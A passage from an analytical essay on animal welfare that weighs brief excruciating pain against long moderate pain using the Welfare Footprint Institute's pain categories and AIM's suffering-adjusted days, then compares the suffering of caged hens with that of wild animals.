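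The dogs would need equal warning and equal freedom to pull away, since otherwise a difference between the groups could come from control. Letting only half the dogs in each group pause the procedure would show how much control matters compared with intention. The researchers would also have to measure how bad the injection was for the dogs, for instance by how much food they would give up to avoid the room where it happened. They would need to subtract how much each dog avoided the teaser before any injection, because a dog may dislike a person without feeling more pain when that person gives the injection.

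If the dogs avoided the teaser's injection more than the clumsy person's even when they had equal control in both cases, malice would matter to people who count only experience, at least for mild pain in dogs. If the difference disappeared once control was equal, these people could ignore the attacker's motives and ask whether the animal could escape.

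## How much worse extreme pain is than moderate pain

People trying to prevent animal pain, whatever its cause, may have to choose between preventing brief extreme pain and preventing longer moderate pain. A chicken reared for meat can have painful legs for weeks and then be in terrible pain for a minute at slaughter, and a charity may have the money to work on only one of these problems. Unless extreme suffering has lexical priority, the choice depends partly on how many seconds of moderate pain are as bad as one second of the worst pain. Estimates range from about 7 seconds to more than 60,000.

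### Four categories of pain

In *Pain Intensity Categories*, the Welfare Footprint Institute, a research group that estimates how long animals spend in pain, sorts pain into four levels by how much it disrupts an animal's life. The Institute uses "pain" for any unpleasant feeling, including hunger, fear and frustration, and "intensity" for how unpleasant the feeling is, regardless of how strong its physical cause is.

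| Category | Behaviour | Can the animal ignore it? | Effect of drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Annoying** | Eats, explores and plays as usual, without crying out | Most of the time | None expected |
| **Hurtful** | Still eats and forages, but explores and grooms less and doesn't play | For a while, if something distracts it | Ordinary doses can remove the pain |
| **Disabling** | Often becomes much less or much more active, and notices little around it | Only very briefly | Only high doses or strong drugs work |
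| **Excruciating** | May scream, shake or run into danger to escape the pain | Never | May need anaesthesia |

Excruciating pain is close to extreme suffering, since animals don't normally tolerate it for even a few seconds. The Institute's examples are scalding and severe burns, so the burned cat and the burned fawn would both be in excruciating pain at least part of the time.

Behaviour can mislead, especially in prey animals, which often hide pain. A hen that sits quietly may be resting or in disabling pain. The Institute's researchers therefore also consider nerve activity, which drugs relieve the pain, and what it might have evolved to do.

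### How Cumulative Pain works

Cumulative Pain is the time an animal spends at each of the four intensities. To estimate it, researchers divide an injury or other problem into phases and estimate how long each one lasts. They are rarely certain how intense a phase is, so they give each category a probability and divide the time accordingly:

time at one intensity = sum over all phases of (probability of that intensity × length of the phase)

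Suppose a hen has an injury that hurts badly for 10 hours and then takes 100 hours to heal. The researchers think the first phase is 60 per cent likely to be disabling and 40 per cent likely to be hurtful, and the second is 80 per cent likely to be hurtful and 20 per cent likely to be annoying. Her Cumulative Pain is 6 hours disabling, 84 hours hurtful and 20 hours annoying. If half the flock has this injury, the average for the flock is half of each figure.

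The Welfare Footprint Institute lists the time animals spend in each intensity of pain and does not combine these times into one score. Combining them would require weights, such as how many hours of hurtful pain equal an hour of disabling pain. The Institute argues that nobody has good evidence for such weights, and that a combined score would hide whether the animals were in agony for a short time or in milder pain for a long time. The same score could also describe a few animals in agony or many in mild pain.

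A combined score would also magnify small errors. Suppose an animal spends 10 minutes at each intensity, and excruciating pain is between 10 and 1,000 times as bad as disabling pain. The 10 excruciating minutes then make up more than 90 per cent of the total, so misjudging their duration by a few minutes could change the total by more than all the milder pain contributes. The weights might also differ between species, or change with how long a pain lasts.

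These are good reasons for publishing the time spent at each of the four pain levels separately, but they don't remove the need for weights. Some readers of the Institute's work have already made up their own weights. The Institute sometimes adds disabling and excruciating time, as in the talk *Quantifying animal suffering and the impact of interventions*, which treats a second of each as equal. This is harmless when a reform reduces both, but it can mislead when one goes up and the other goes down.

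### The ratio that slaughter would need

The simplest method, which goes back to the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham, is to multiply intensity by duration. A pain that is eight times as intense as another and lasts twice as long is then 16 times as bad.

Suppose slaughter takes 30 seconds of a chicken's 47-day life. There are 4,060,800 seconds in 47 days, so:

4,060,800 / 30 = 135,360

Slaughter would have to be about 135,360 times as bad per second as the rest of her life for the two to be equally bad in total. This assumes that every moment of the rest of her life is equally bad, even when she is asleep. If she is in pain only a tenth of the time and the other moments are neutral, slaughter would have to be about 13,500 times as bad per second as that pain.

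Slaughterhouses often stun chickens in electrified water, and some use settings that protect the meat but are worse at making birds unconscious. The Institute estimates that the average bird spends about 70 seconds in excruciating pain with those settings, while lameness causes the average fast-growing chicken about 54 hours of disabling pain and 224 hours of hurtful pain. For the slaughter to be as bad as the disabling pain alone, excruciating pain would have to be nearly 3,000 times as bad as disabling pain, second for second. Including the hurtful pain raises the ratio to about 14,000 if hurtful pain is as bad as disabling pain. If it is a quarter as bad, which is more plausible, the ratio is about 5,600.

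The Institute also compares the same slaughter with the chronic hunger that restricted feeding causes in the hens that produce meat chickens. For slaughter to matter as much as this hunger, the ratio would have to be more than 300,000, even though this again counts hurtful pain as equal to disabling pain. These figures leave out infections and other harms that result from lameness and hunger, and including them would raise the ratios. But the figures compare whole problems, not reforms. Better stunning might remove almost all of the 70 seconds, whereas a healthier breed of chicken would still have some lameness.

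### What people report about their own pain

Animals can't say how much worse one pain is than another, so most estimates of the ratio come from humans. In 1980 Wallenstein and colleagues fitted curves to the ratings of patients who had cancer or were recovering from surgery. The patients described their pain in words, which the researchers numbered from 1 to 8. For the surgical patients, the best fit was a power law:

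badness = 0.99 × (category number)^2.99

The exponent was 2.14 for the cancer patients. The Institute's researchers took these curves to suggest that disabling pain might be 94 to 496 times as bad as annoying pain. They doubted that any of the patients had been in excruciating pain as the Institute defines it.

Vasco Grilo, a persistent critic of such estimates, pointed out that category 1 meant no pain. If annoying pain matches category 3, "weak", the same curves make disabling pain only about 8 to 19 times as bad. The numbers were also only labels for words. Adding another word between "mild" and "moderate" would renumber the stronger pains and change the exponent without changing anyone's pain.

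*Universal Suffering Units (USU)* (2026) proposes a similar power law for adding up suffering over time. For a pain of 10 to be 1,000 times as bad as a pain of 5, the exponent would have to be about 10.

Laboratory studies have produced much larger ratios. In one, the strongest electric shock felt more than 3,000 times as bad as the mildest. But any strong pain seems enormous compared with one that people can barely feel, and much of the pain on farms is well above barely noticeable.

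Health economists use trade-offs instead of ratings. *How much should we value averting a Day Lived in Extreme Suffering* (Parra, 2025) describes two common methods. In a time trade-off, people say how many years of perfect health would be worth as much to them as, say, 20 years with chronic pain. In a standard gamble, they say how high a risk of death they would accept for a cure.

The answers depend heavily on how researchers ask. When patients with chronic pain answered on paper, they rated severe pain as 6.5 times as bad as mild pain, but in face-to-face interviews they rated it as only 1.7 times as bad. Parra also describes a study by Peter Ubel and colleagues, in which people rated several conditions from 0 to 1. Their ratings implied that curing one person of appendicitis was worth as much as curing 10 people of constant, often severe headaches. When the researchers asked directly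 how many headache cures would be worth one appendicitis cure, the answer was 800. The study involves more than pain, because untreated appendicitis kills, but it shows that the method alone can change a ratio by a factor of 80.

Official measures of ill health are even less useful for extreme pain. They give each condition a disability weight between 0, for perfect health, and 1, for death. In *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people*, the last phase of a terminal illness has a weight of 0.515 with medication and 0.588 without it. Going without medication can mean much more pain, yet it raises the weight by only 14 per cent. Parra points out that even a weight of 1 would make an hour of surgery without anaesthetic equal to losing just one hour of healthy life. Most people would give up far more than an hour to avoid that pain.

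Some surveys ask about pain that people have felt. One asked 37 women, before and after they gave birth, whether they would prefer 2 hours of pain at 9 out of 10 or 18 hours at 1 out of 10. Intensity times duration is 18 in both cases, but most chose the long, mild pain, which suggests that a 9 is more than nine times as bad as a 1. About a third chose the short, severe pain, so no single ratio describes all the women.

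Andrés Gómez-Emilsson and Chris Percy asked people how much worse their worst experience was than their second worst. The average answer was over 100,000, though a few enormous answers can greatly raise an average. For pleasures, the average was 7.2.

Memory is a problem for all such surveys. *How to quantify global human suffering?* reports a pilot survey of 485 people by OPIS, a group that works to prevent intense suffering. People with cluster headaches, which are among the most painful conditions known, estimated that they spent an average of 112 days a year in extreme suffering, or about 31 per cent of the time. Yet only 4 of the 42 who had the condition at the time of the survey, or about 10 per cent, rated their suffering as extreme while they were answering. They may have overestimated in hindsight, but the 10 per cent figure may also be too low, because people are unlikely to fill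 in a questionnaire during an attack.

In the same survey, none of the 160 people who had been burned chose burns as one of the main sources of suffering in their lives. Most of their burns were probably minor, but the finding is some evidence that brief pain matters less to people, looking back, than conditions that last or keep returning.

### The 2023 workshop

In April 2023, animal welfare scientists, pain scientists and philosophers met in Vancouver to look for an experiment that could settle whether severity or duration matters more. McAuliffe and Shriver (2023) report in *“Dimensions of Pain” workshop* that the group didn't find one.

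One experiment would teach animals that one place goes with a short, severe pain and another with a long, mild one, then see which place they avoid. This could overstate how bad severe pain is, because severe pain evolved to prompt an immediate response, and an animal may avoid it even when the longer pain is worse overall. Another experiment would measure how hard animals work to prevent each pain. This would understate a huge difference in badness, because no animal can work 100,000 times as hard in one session. The results would be convincing if the two methods agreed despite their opposite biases, but McAuliffe and Shriver expect the biases to be too large for the methods to agree. No brain scan or blood test can measure an animal's total pain over its life, either.

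The participants disagreed about what to do in the meantime. One thought that brief, severe harms already get too much attention because they are so striking. Others wanted to give them priority because they are easier to fix. McAuliffe and Shriver concluded that when a harm is at least moderately severe and lasts thousands of times as long as a more severe one, people should presume that the longer harm causes more suffering. They argued that moderate pain is already unpleasant enough to make an animal deal with an injury, so it is unclear why evolution would have made any pain thousands of times worse.

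This argument has some force, but a burning animal needs to drop everything else at once, and nobody knows how bad a pain must be to make it do so. McAuliffe and Shriver accept that they may be wrong, and give a credence of about 20 per cent to the view that the most severe harms to farmed animals cause at least as much suffering as the longest-lasting ones. They suggest spending perhaps 20 per cent of resources on the most severe harms. The share of resources needn't match the credence, because even a small chance that these brief harms are vastly worse could justify spending more than a fifth of resources on them.

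### The dispute over suffering-adjusted days

Ambitious Impact (AIM), an organisation that helps start new charities, developed suffering-adjusted days to compare projects for different animals. The measure converts time spent at each intensity of pain into an equivalent amount of disabling pain and adjusts for differences between species.

In 2025 AIM combined two sets of estimates of how bad excruciating pain is relative to hurtful pain. The first set, weighted at 45 per cent, gave a ratio of about 7, and the second, weighted at 55 per cent, gave a ratio of about 62,800. AIM's overall ratio was about 1,000.

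The result depends on how one averages the two ratios. A weighted geometric mean, which averages their logarithms, gives about 1,050. An ordinary weighted average gives about 34,500. Averaging the badness of hurtful pain as a fraction of that of excruciating pain, then inverting the answer, gives about 16. When estimates are this far apart, the choice of average affects the result more than most of the evidence does.

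AIM's 2026 revision drew on 15 studies and other pieces of evidence, and lowered the ratio to about 50. Grilo objected to what this implies. If a person is indifferent between 10 hours of hurtful pain and 12 minutes of excruciating pain, the two are equally bad in total, so:

(10 × 60 minutes) / 12 minutes = 50

Grilo thinks practically everyone would choose the 10 hours, given that excruciating pain means something like severe burns over much of the body. He offered to bet $10,000 that more than two thirds of people would. A researcher who had worked on the revision thought people would be indifferent on average, and cited the women who preferred a short, severe pain to a long, mild one. He also warned that people would answer differently if the question mentioned torture rather than a pain of 9.5 out of 10.

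Grilo has the stronger argument about what the ratio should mean. A woman who rates labour pain at 9 may not have felt anything like being scalded alive, so her choice is weak evidence about the Institute's top category. But Grilo's confidence about what people would choose doesn't replace asking them.

Fairless, Murar and Cox (2026) released the revised guidance in June in *Growth Research, a Methods Site, and SADs 2.0 (AIM Research Update)*. In its figures, excruciating pain is 11.7 times as bad as disabling pain and hurtful pain is 0.244 times as bad, so excruciating pain is 48 times as bad as hurtful pain. AIM had already decided in April to give priority to the time spent at each pain intensity and keep the combined score for information only, because it was so unsure of the ratios.

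This change makes little difference to the choice between slaughter and lameness. Slaughter with poor stunning would outweigh lameness only if excruciating pain were at least about 5,600 times as bad as disabling pain, which is nearly 500 times AIM's ratio of 11.7. The weights matter more in closer cases. Grilo notes that moving hens from furnished cages, which have perches and nests, to cage-free barns may reduce their annoying and hurtful pain, but that the effect on disabling and excruciating pain is unclear. If the move increased those worse kinds of pain, whether it helped the hens would depend on the weights.

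### Whether simple animals can reach the top

The Institute anchors its categories to human experience. An hour of excruciating pain would therefore be as bad for a shrimp as for a person, if shrimps can feel such pain. Wladimir Alonso and Cynthia Schuck-Paim, who developed the method, treat this as a temporary assumption. Alonso finds it very implausible that shrimps can feel as much as humans.

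The range of an animal's pain is how bad it can get, and its resolution is how many levels of pain the animal can tell apart. A fly may need only a few levels, because it can respond to a threat in only a few ways. But those levels need not be mild. In principle, a simple animal could feel either no pain or agony, with nothing in between.

Alonso and Schuck-Paim think that extreme is unlikely. More intense pain probably requires more nerve activity and so more energy, and a weak feeling might be enough to make a simple animal flee as fast as it can. Alonso suspects that worms feel only mild pain but that mice can suffer about as badly as monkeys, since their brains differ mainly in thinking rather than feeling.

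The argument from energy is suggestive at best. In vertebrates, stronger pain goes with more nerve activity, but that doesn't show that the strongest signal in a small nervous system feels milder than the strongest in a large one.

Behaviour can't easily show how intense an animal's pain is. A shrimp that thrashes and ignores everything else might fit the description of excruciating pain, but this could be the worst pain a shrimp can feel, which may be milder than excruciating pain in other animals. Researchers could define the top category as each species' own worst pain, but then an hour of it in a shrimp would not be comparable with an hour of it in a chicken.

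Counting neurons doesn't help much. Shrimps have roughly a millionth as many as humans. An hour of disabling pain is a millionth as bad for a shrimp as for a human if the intensity of pain is proportional to the number of neurons, and equally bad if the intensity doesn't depend on the number. For shrimps and insects, this uncertainty could be larger than the uncertainty about the weights.

### What would narrow the range

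A survey of people who have felt both moderate and extreme pain would probably help most. Grilo suggests asking people with cluster headaches. Parra recommends prioritizing people in a period of attacks, because their memories are fresh, and people with a long history of extreme pain, because they have more to compare it with.

Researchers would first have to agree on which pains count as excruciating. Parra tentatively classifies severe cluster headaches as excruciating, and an attack can last three hours. But Schuck-Paim has said that nobody can sustain excruciating pain for hours without the nervous system shutting down. If she is right, some of these patients may be describing disabling rather than excruciating pain.

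The survey should use the Institute's definitions and cover pain lasting seconds or minutes as well as hours, since excruciating pain at slaughter is usually brief. It could also test whether each person's answers are consistent. Someone who thinks disabling pain is 10 times as bad as hurtful pain, and excruciating pain 50 times as bad as disabling pain, should think excruciating pain is 500 times as bad as hurtful pain. If most people's answers were inconsistent, that would be a reason to doubt that a fixed ratio exists.

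Money might provide a scale with equal units for measuring pain. New Atlas describes experiments that tested a monetary measure of pain against the usual rating scales, using electric shocks or heat on 330 healthy adults. But volunteers can safely feel only fairly mild pain, and a rich person may pay more than a poor one to avoid the same pain.

Animals' choices between gambles could provide some evidence. Suppose a rat can choose between a guaranteed mild shock and a 1 in 20 chance of a stronger shock of the same length. If it still has no preference after many trials, the stronger shock is about 20 times as bad for it, provided it judges the risk accurately. To avoid causing new pain, researchers could offer different chances of pain relief to animals that are already in pain.

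Fairless would rather spend the money on measuring how long animals spend in pain on different kinds of farm. He doubts that a survey of one unusual group of patients would apply to other people, let alone to chickens. His priority is reasonable when one problem lasts thousands of times as long as another, as lameness does compared with slaughter. But one good survey would be cheap compared with the campaigns that depend on these numbers, and it wouldn't need to find the exact ratio. If nearly everyone put excruciating pain at less than 1,000 times as bad as disabling pain, the case for tackling lameness before stunning would be much stronger. If many people who had felt both put it above 10,000, slaughter would deserve far more attention than it does under AIM's current ratio.

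## Whether farmed or wild animals have the worse lives

Comparing the lives of farmed and wild animals involves the same trade-off between long moderate pain and brief extreme pain. A caged hen may be in moderate pain for most of a year, while a gazelle may live well for years and then die in agony. The easiest first step is to compare individual animals, ignoring how many there are of each kind.

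One life can be worse than another because it contains more suffering in total, or because a larger share of it is suffering. A fish that hatches, starves for a day and dies has a life that is nearly all bad, but a hen who lives for more than a year can suffer far more in total. A life is net-negative if it contains more bad than good for the animal, so judging whether it is requires knowing about the animal's pleasure as well as its suffering.

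### Pain on farms

The Welfare Footprint Institute estimates that a hen in a conventional cage spends about 324 hours in disabling pain and 3,036 hours in hurtful pain because she can't do things she is strongly motivated to do, such as nest, perch, forage and bathe in dust. Adding the Institute's figures for broken breastbones, pecking wounds, infections and transport brings the totals to about 430 and 4,050 hours. Frustration accounts for three quarters of her time in pain at these two levels.

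Some of these hours overlap, because a hen can have a broken bone and want a nest at the same time. The Welfare Footprint Institute assumes that hens lay for 40 to 60 weeks, which is at most 10,080 hours, but her total is over 11,000 hours when annoying pain is included. If two pains at once are less than twice as bad as one, the totals overstate how much she suffers, but they also leave out her first 20 weeks and many lesser problems.

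Caged hens spend an average of about 3 minutes in excruciating pain. Most spend none, but about one in 50 dies of acute peritonitis, an abdominal infection, after roughly two hours of excruciating pain.

Chickens reared for meat live only about six weeks. Welfare Footprint Institute's *The Better Chicken Commitment* estimates that slower-growing breeds and better conditions would spare each bird 33 hours of disabling pain (a 66 per cent reduction), 79 hours of hurtful pain (24 per cent) and 25 seconds of excruciating pain (78 per cent). These figures imply that a conventional bird has about 50 hours of disabling pain, 330 hours of hurtful pain and 32 seconds of excruciating pain. The figures are rough. The total for disabling pain is lower than the 54 hours already mentioned for lameness alone, and the Institute's range for hurtful pain includes a possible increase.

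| | Hurtful | Disabling | Excruciating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hen in a conventional cage, while laying | 4,050 hours | 430 hours | 3 minutes |
| Fast-growing meat chicken, before slaughter | 330 hours | 50 hours | 32 seconds |
| Hen that breeds meat chickens, hunger alone | 4,170 hours | 2,000 hours | None |
| Slaughter with effective electrical stunning | 62 seconds | 70 seconds | 1 second |
| Slaughter with weak electrical stunning | 68 seconds | 156 seconds | 70 seconds |
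| Slaughter of a bird still conscious when scalded | 154 seconds | 367 seconds | 116 seconds |

Over her life, the caged hen has more than eight times as much disabling pain as the meat chicken, but she lives much longer, and each has a little over an hour of disabling pain per day. The breeding hens fare worst, because farmers restrict their food to stop them growing too fast. At a 2024 workshop on the Welfare Footprint Project, Cynthia Schuck-Paim said that the suffering of breeding females had shocked her, and that they get little attention because there are fewer of them.

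How much a farmed hen suffers depends heavily on her housing. The Institute estimates that a hen in a cage-free aviary has about 155 hours of disabling pain and 1,740 hours of hurtful pain, which is 275 and 2,313 fewer hours, respectively, than a hen in a conventional cage. A comparison between farmed and wild animals therefore needs to specify the kind of farm.

Rethink Priorities' *Interrater reliability of the Cumulative Pain Framework* tested the reliability of such numbers by having three animal welfare scientists independently repeat four of the Institute's estimates, using the same references. The Institute's figures were generally lower than theirs, which suggests that it doesn't exaggerate. But the scientists often disagreed, and a value within one person's range was usually more likely than not to fall outside another's. They agreed more about the severity of sudden injuries than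 about that of chronic problems. Most of a caged hen's pain is chronic, so its intensity is less certain than its duration.

### How wild animals die

There are no comparable hour-by-hour estimates for the gazelle. In *Positive Wild Animal Welfare*, Browning and Veit (2023) argue that philosophers have exaggerated how much wild animals suffer, and they begin with predation. Most predators kill their prey quickly once they catch it, because otherwise it might escape. A bite to the skull or the back of the neck may leave little time for pain. Hyenas and African wild dogs sometimes eat an animal while it is still alive, but even these slow deaths take minutes rather than hours, and McMahan gives a figure of "a quarter of an hour or more".

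Shock may also dull the pain. The explorer David Livingstone felt dreamy while a lion had hold of him, and noticed his injuries only after he escaped. Animals that hyenas are eating rarely struggle much. Rats become less sensitive to pain when they encounter a cat. Naltrexone, a drug that blocks opioids, reverses this effect, so the rats' bodies seem to produce their own painkillers.

This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't show that being eaten is painless. McMahan notes that people's reports of severe injuries range from numbness to extreme pain and terror. An animal that stops struggling may be exhausted, and a rat that feels less pain may still be terrified. Browning and Veit argue that strong pain during an attack would hinder escape, so natural selection should favour suppressing it until afterwards. That is plausible while the animal can still get away. Once it can't, natural selection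 no longer favours suppressing the pain, though the painkilling response may continue anyway.

Starvation and disease can take days or weeks to kill. Browning and Veit expect these longer deaths to be less intense, since excruciating experiences rarely last long. But an animal that starves over two weeks is hungry and weak for 336 hours, far longer than any predator takes to kill it. If the worst of this is disabling, starvation may involve more suffering than being eaten, unless we give excruciating pain a very high weight.

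The suffering caused by parasites is harder to assess. An infection may last for months without killing its host, and a biologist who finds worms in a deer's lungs cannot tell from them how the deer feels. The number of infected animals is therefore a poor measure of how much suffering parasites cause.

Researchers are only beginning to measure how bad wild deaths are, and most claims about them still rest on observed behaviour, accounts from a few human survivors and reasoning about evolution. Wild Animal Initiative, a research organisation, warns that scientists often treat physiological markers as signs of welfare without first checking that they are. It says a recently proposed procedure for checking them remains largely theoretical.

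### Fear and pleasure in wild lives

Prey animals might also suffer from constant fear. They breed less and change where and when they feed when predators are around, and these effects disappear when people keep the predators out. Laboratory rats and mice that can't escape a predator show strong signs of stress, which fade slowly.

Browning and Veit reply that an animal can be cautious without being afraid, just as people look both ways before crossing a road. They also doubt that many animals live in chronic stress, because it weakens the immune system, so natural selection should limit it. The laboratory animals had little control over their situation, unlike a deer that can move to another valley. These are good reasons not to treat every change in behaviour as a sign of fear, but they don't show that wild animals like the deer feel fine.

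Browning and Veit mainly object that other writers list the bad things in wild lives and leave out the good ones. Unpleasant feelings often come with pleasant ones. Hunger makes an animal look for food, and eating is enjoyable. A cold animal feels good when it curls up in a warm den. Animals may also enjoy playing, mating, exploring and caring for their young, and birds' brains seem to reward them for singing. Browning and Veit also suggest that merely being alive may feel mildly good, though this is speculation.

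The pairing argument works best for animals that get what they seek. A young bird that never finds enough food feels hunger without much of the pleasure of eating. The argument also gives a reason to think that cages are especially bad, because a hen that wants to build a nest and can't feels frustration but never the satisfaction of building one. She still gets some pleasure from eating.

Christopher Belshaw denies that pleasure can make up for suffering in an animal's life. In his view, an animal's mind doesn't connect its past and future closely enough for a good day to compensate for a bad one. Tatjana Višak answers that pleasure is good for animals in the same way as for humans, and that this doesn't depend on how closely the parts of a life are connected. If Belshaw were right, one episode of intense suffering would make any animal's life not worth living, whether on a farm or in the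 wild.

### Young that die soon after hatching

An adult gazelle is not a typical wild animal. *Towards Welfare Biology* (Ng 1995) lists a bullfrog as laying 6,000 to 20,000 eggs in one brood, and a scallop about two million. If the population stays steady, all but about two of a pair's young die early, as with Sagoff's trout and cod.

Ng, an economist, thinks that an animal that survives and mates probably has a good life overall, but finds it "difficult to imagine" that one that starves or gets eaten first does. In his example, an adult has ten young. Three survive, with a lifetime welfare of 2 each, and seven die early, with a welfare of −1 each:

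(3 × 2) − (7 × 1) = −1

If the adult had only five young and two survived, the total would be +1. Ng made up these numbers to show how having more young can lower the total, so they aren't evidence that dying young is worth −1.

Whether the early deaths outweigh the survivors' good lives depends on when sentience begins and how long dying takes. Browning and Veit adapt an example from Horta. A cod produces two million eggs, of which 10 per cent hatch. Each hatchling has a 10 per cent chance of being sentient and, if it is, suffers for 10 seconds before it dies. The expected suffering is:

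2,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 10 seconds = 200,000 seconds, or about 2.3 days

Two cod survive and live for 5,840 days each. Suppose the dying cod suffer at an intensity of 100 out of 100, and the survivors' lives are only just good, at 0.1 out of 100. The survivors' enjoyment is then worth as much as 11.7 days at full intensity:

2 × 5,840 × 0.1 / 100 = 11.7 days

Enjoyment therefore outweighs suffering about five times over. (Browning and Veit say over eight times, but their own numbers give five.) Small changes to the assumptions can reverse this result:

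| Chance that a hatchling is sentient | Time spent dying | Suffering, in days at full intensity | Which is greater? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 seconds | 2.3 | Enjoyment |
| 10% | 1 minute | 13.9 | Suffering |
| 100% | 10 seconds | 23.1 | Suffering |
| 1% | 1 minute | 1.4 | Enjoyment |

The balance tips when dying takes about 50 seconds if each hatchling has a 10 per cent chance of being sentient, or 5 seconds if every hatchling is sentient. A larva swallowed by a bigger fish may die within 5 seconds, but one that starves will take longer.

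Nobody knows when cod become sentient. Browning and Veit point out that many larvae have undeveloped nervous systems and sense organs. They add that if survival is mostly luck, an ability to suffer would use resources while doing little to help larvae survive. That argument is weaker for larvae that can dodge a predator or search for food, since feelings might help them do so.

The cod example adds up a whole family's experiences, so its result doesn't rule out most cod having bad lives. A hatchling swallowed on its first day may have a net-negative life even if the two survivors more than make up for it. But it suffers for only seconds, while a caged hen spends hundreds of hours in disabling pain. Its life may contain less good than hers but also far less suffering.

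### An evolutionary argument and its correction

Ng also tried to show from evolutionary theory that suffering outweighs enjoyment in nature. Feelings take energy and brain tissue, so he assumed that natural selection produces the strongest incentives it can from a given amount of these resources. He also assumed that enjoyment and suffering take the same resources to produce, and that each extra unit of resources produces less additional feeling than the one before. Since most animals fail to reproduce, he concluded that total suffering must exceed total enjoyment. He called this conclusion the Buddhist Premise.

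Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, found a mistake in the proof. When more animals fail, more of them suffer, but making failure painful also takes more resources, because more animals need the capacity to suffer. Natural selection should therefore make each failure less painful. The mistake was to underestimate how large this reduction could be.

Suppose that the amount of feeling equals the resources spent on it raised to some power *a* between 0 and 1, and that *n* animals fail for each one that succeeds. In Groff and Ng's model, the ratio of total suffering to total enjoyment is then:

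n^((1 − 2a) / (1 − a))

If eight animals fail for each success, and the successful animal's enjoyment counts as 1, the results are:

| Power *a* | Suffering of each animal that fails | Total suffering of all eight |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/2 | 4 |
| 1/2 | 1/8 | 1 |
| 3/4 | 1/512 | 1/64 |

Suffering is four times as great as enjoyment in the first case, equal to it in the second and tiny in the third. All three cases fit Ng's original assumptions, so those assumptions don't determine which is greater. Groff and Ng also tried a logarithmic relationship between resources and feeling, which resembles how people perceive differences in length. Again, either could be greater, though suffering was more likely to exceed enjoyment in animals with more intense experiences.

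Groff and Ng conclude that evolutionary theory alone gives no reason to think wild lives are mostly good or mostly bad, and that writers who relied on the 1995 proof should become less pessimistic. Browning and Veit complain that people still cite the proof and ignore the correction. But the correction only removes one argument that wild lives are mostly bad. It isn't evidence that they are good, and it doesn't affect Ng's simpler point that most young animals die before they have had much chance to enjoy anything.

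### Fifteen lives on one scale

In 2018 Charity Entrepreneurship, now called Ambitious Impact, tried to compare farmed and wild lives directly in *From humans in Canada to battery caged chickens in the United States*. The comparison covers 15 cases: six kinds of wild animal, seven kinds of farmed animal and two groups of humans. Researchers wrote a short report on each case, and eight people scored each one from −100 to 100. A score of 0 meant the rater couldn't tell whether the life was good or bad overall.

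Charity Entrepreneurship divided the 100 points among eight criteria:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Death rate and causes of death | 20 |
| Whether a human would choose this life without knowing who they would be | 20 |
| Disease, injury and impairment | 17 |
| Thirst, hunger and malnutrition | 15 |
| Anxiety, fear, pain and distress | 15 |
| Environmental challenges | 5 |
| Biological markers, such as stress hormones | 4 |
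| Restrictions on behaviour and social contact | 4 |

Faunalytics' *Rating Animals’ Quality Of Life* reports average quality-of-life scores ranging from 81 to −57. Wild chimpanzees were the only non-human animals with a positive score. Beef cows scored highest among the farmed animals, and the raters considered their lives close to neutral. Factory-farmed turkeys, meat chickens and hens in battery cages scored lowest, but wild fish and wild insects were also near the bottom. Several wild animals scored lower than the researchers had expected.

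These scores are informed impressions rather than measurements. The researchers spent no more than five hours on each report and found information on wild animals especially scarce. All eight raters had broadly utilitarian views, and three worked for the organisation. "Wild bug" was a single case, based mostly on evidence about ants, bees, flies and beetles, though an ant and a fly may have very different lives.

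The choice of criteria also affected the ranking. A high death rate counts heavily against fish and insects, so the scores partly assume what the argument from reproduction is meant to prove. Answers to whether a human would choose to be a fish may reflect human preferences more than the lives of fish. Restrictions on behaviour get only 4 points, but the Welfare Footprint Institute estimates that they cause three quarters of a caged hen's hurtful and disabling pain. Unless raters counted her frustration as distress, the scores understated the harm of cages, yet she still ranked close to last.

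The ranking is therefore reasonable evidence that caged hens have very bad lives, but much weaker evidence about whether a wild fish's life is better or worse than a farmed cow's.

### An illustration: one hen and one gazelle

The following comparison is only an illustration. It compares the pain of an average caged hen with the death of one gazelle that spends 15 minutes in excruciating pain while hyenas eat it. It leaves out pleasure, annoying pain and everything that happened earlier in the gazelle's life.

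Suppose an hour of disabling pain is as bad as 4 hours of hurtful pain, which is close to Ambitious Impact's current estimate. The hen's hurtful and disabling pain then equals 4,050 + (4 × 430) = 5,770 hours of hurtful pain. She also has 3 minutes, or 0.05 hours, of excruciating pain, and the gazelle has 0.25 hours. Let *w* be the number of hours of hurtful pain that are as bad as one hour of excruciating pain:

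hen = 5,770 + 0.05w

gazelle = 0.25w

The low weight in the table below is roughly the one Ambitious Impact currently uses, and the high weight is the larger of the two estimates it combined in 2025.

| Weight *w* | Hen's life | Gazelle's death | Which is worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5,773 | 13 | Hen's life |
| 28,850 | 7,213 | 7,213 | Equal |
| 62,800 | 8,910 | 15,700 | Gazelle's death |

The ranking reverses at a weight of about 29,000. With the low weight, the hen's life is more than 400 times as bad as the gazelle's death, so moderate errors in the estimate of her hours in pain wouldn't change the ranking. Browning and Veit say that a painful death is unlikely to outweigh a good life, which also assumes that the weight isn't very high. At a weight of 62,800, the gazelle's 15 minutes are as bad as nearly two years of continuous hurtful pain.

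Replacing the hen with a meat chicken lowers the reversal point to about 2,200, because the chicken has much less time to suffer. The length of the gazelle's death matters just as much. If it spends only 5 minutes in excruciating pain, the weight must be over 170,000 for its death to be worse than the hen's life. If it spends less than 3 minutes, no weight is high enough, because the average hen spends longer than that in excruciating pain. A burned fawn that spent 12 of its 120 hours in excruciating pain would suffer more than the hen at any weight above about 480.

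A wild animal could also suffer as much as the hen without any excruciating pain. If parasites kept a deer in hurtful pain for 16 hours a day, it would reach the equivalent of 5,770 hours in about a year. Leaving aside any pleasures either animal had, the deer would then be about as badly off as the hen, even with the low weight. Finding out how often parasites cause that much pain would therefore help the comparison more than further descriptions of hyenas killing prey.

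## Whether wild suffering should be set against farm suffering in practice

A caged hen's life may contain more suffering than a gazelle's death, but wild animals are so numerous that total suffering could still be greater in the wild than on farms. Some people conclude that animal charities should shift their focus from farmed to wild animals. Others suggest that farming may do some good by taking over land where wild animals would have suffered.

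These conclusions depend on different questions: whether farms or the wild contain more suffering, whether farming's harm to farm animals can be offset by the wild suffering it prevents, and where to spend money first. Someone could think that most suffering is in the wild, that this doesn't justify caging any animal, and that a charity with a million dollars should still spend it on getting hens out of cages.

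### Counting farmed and wild animals

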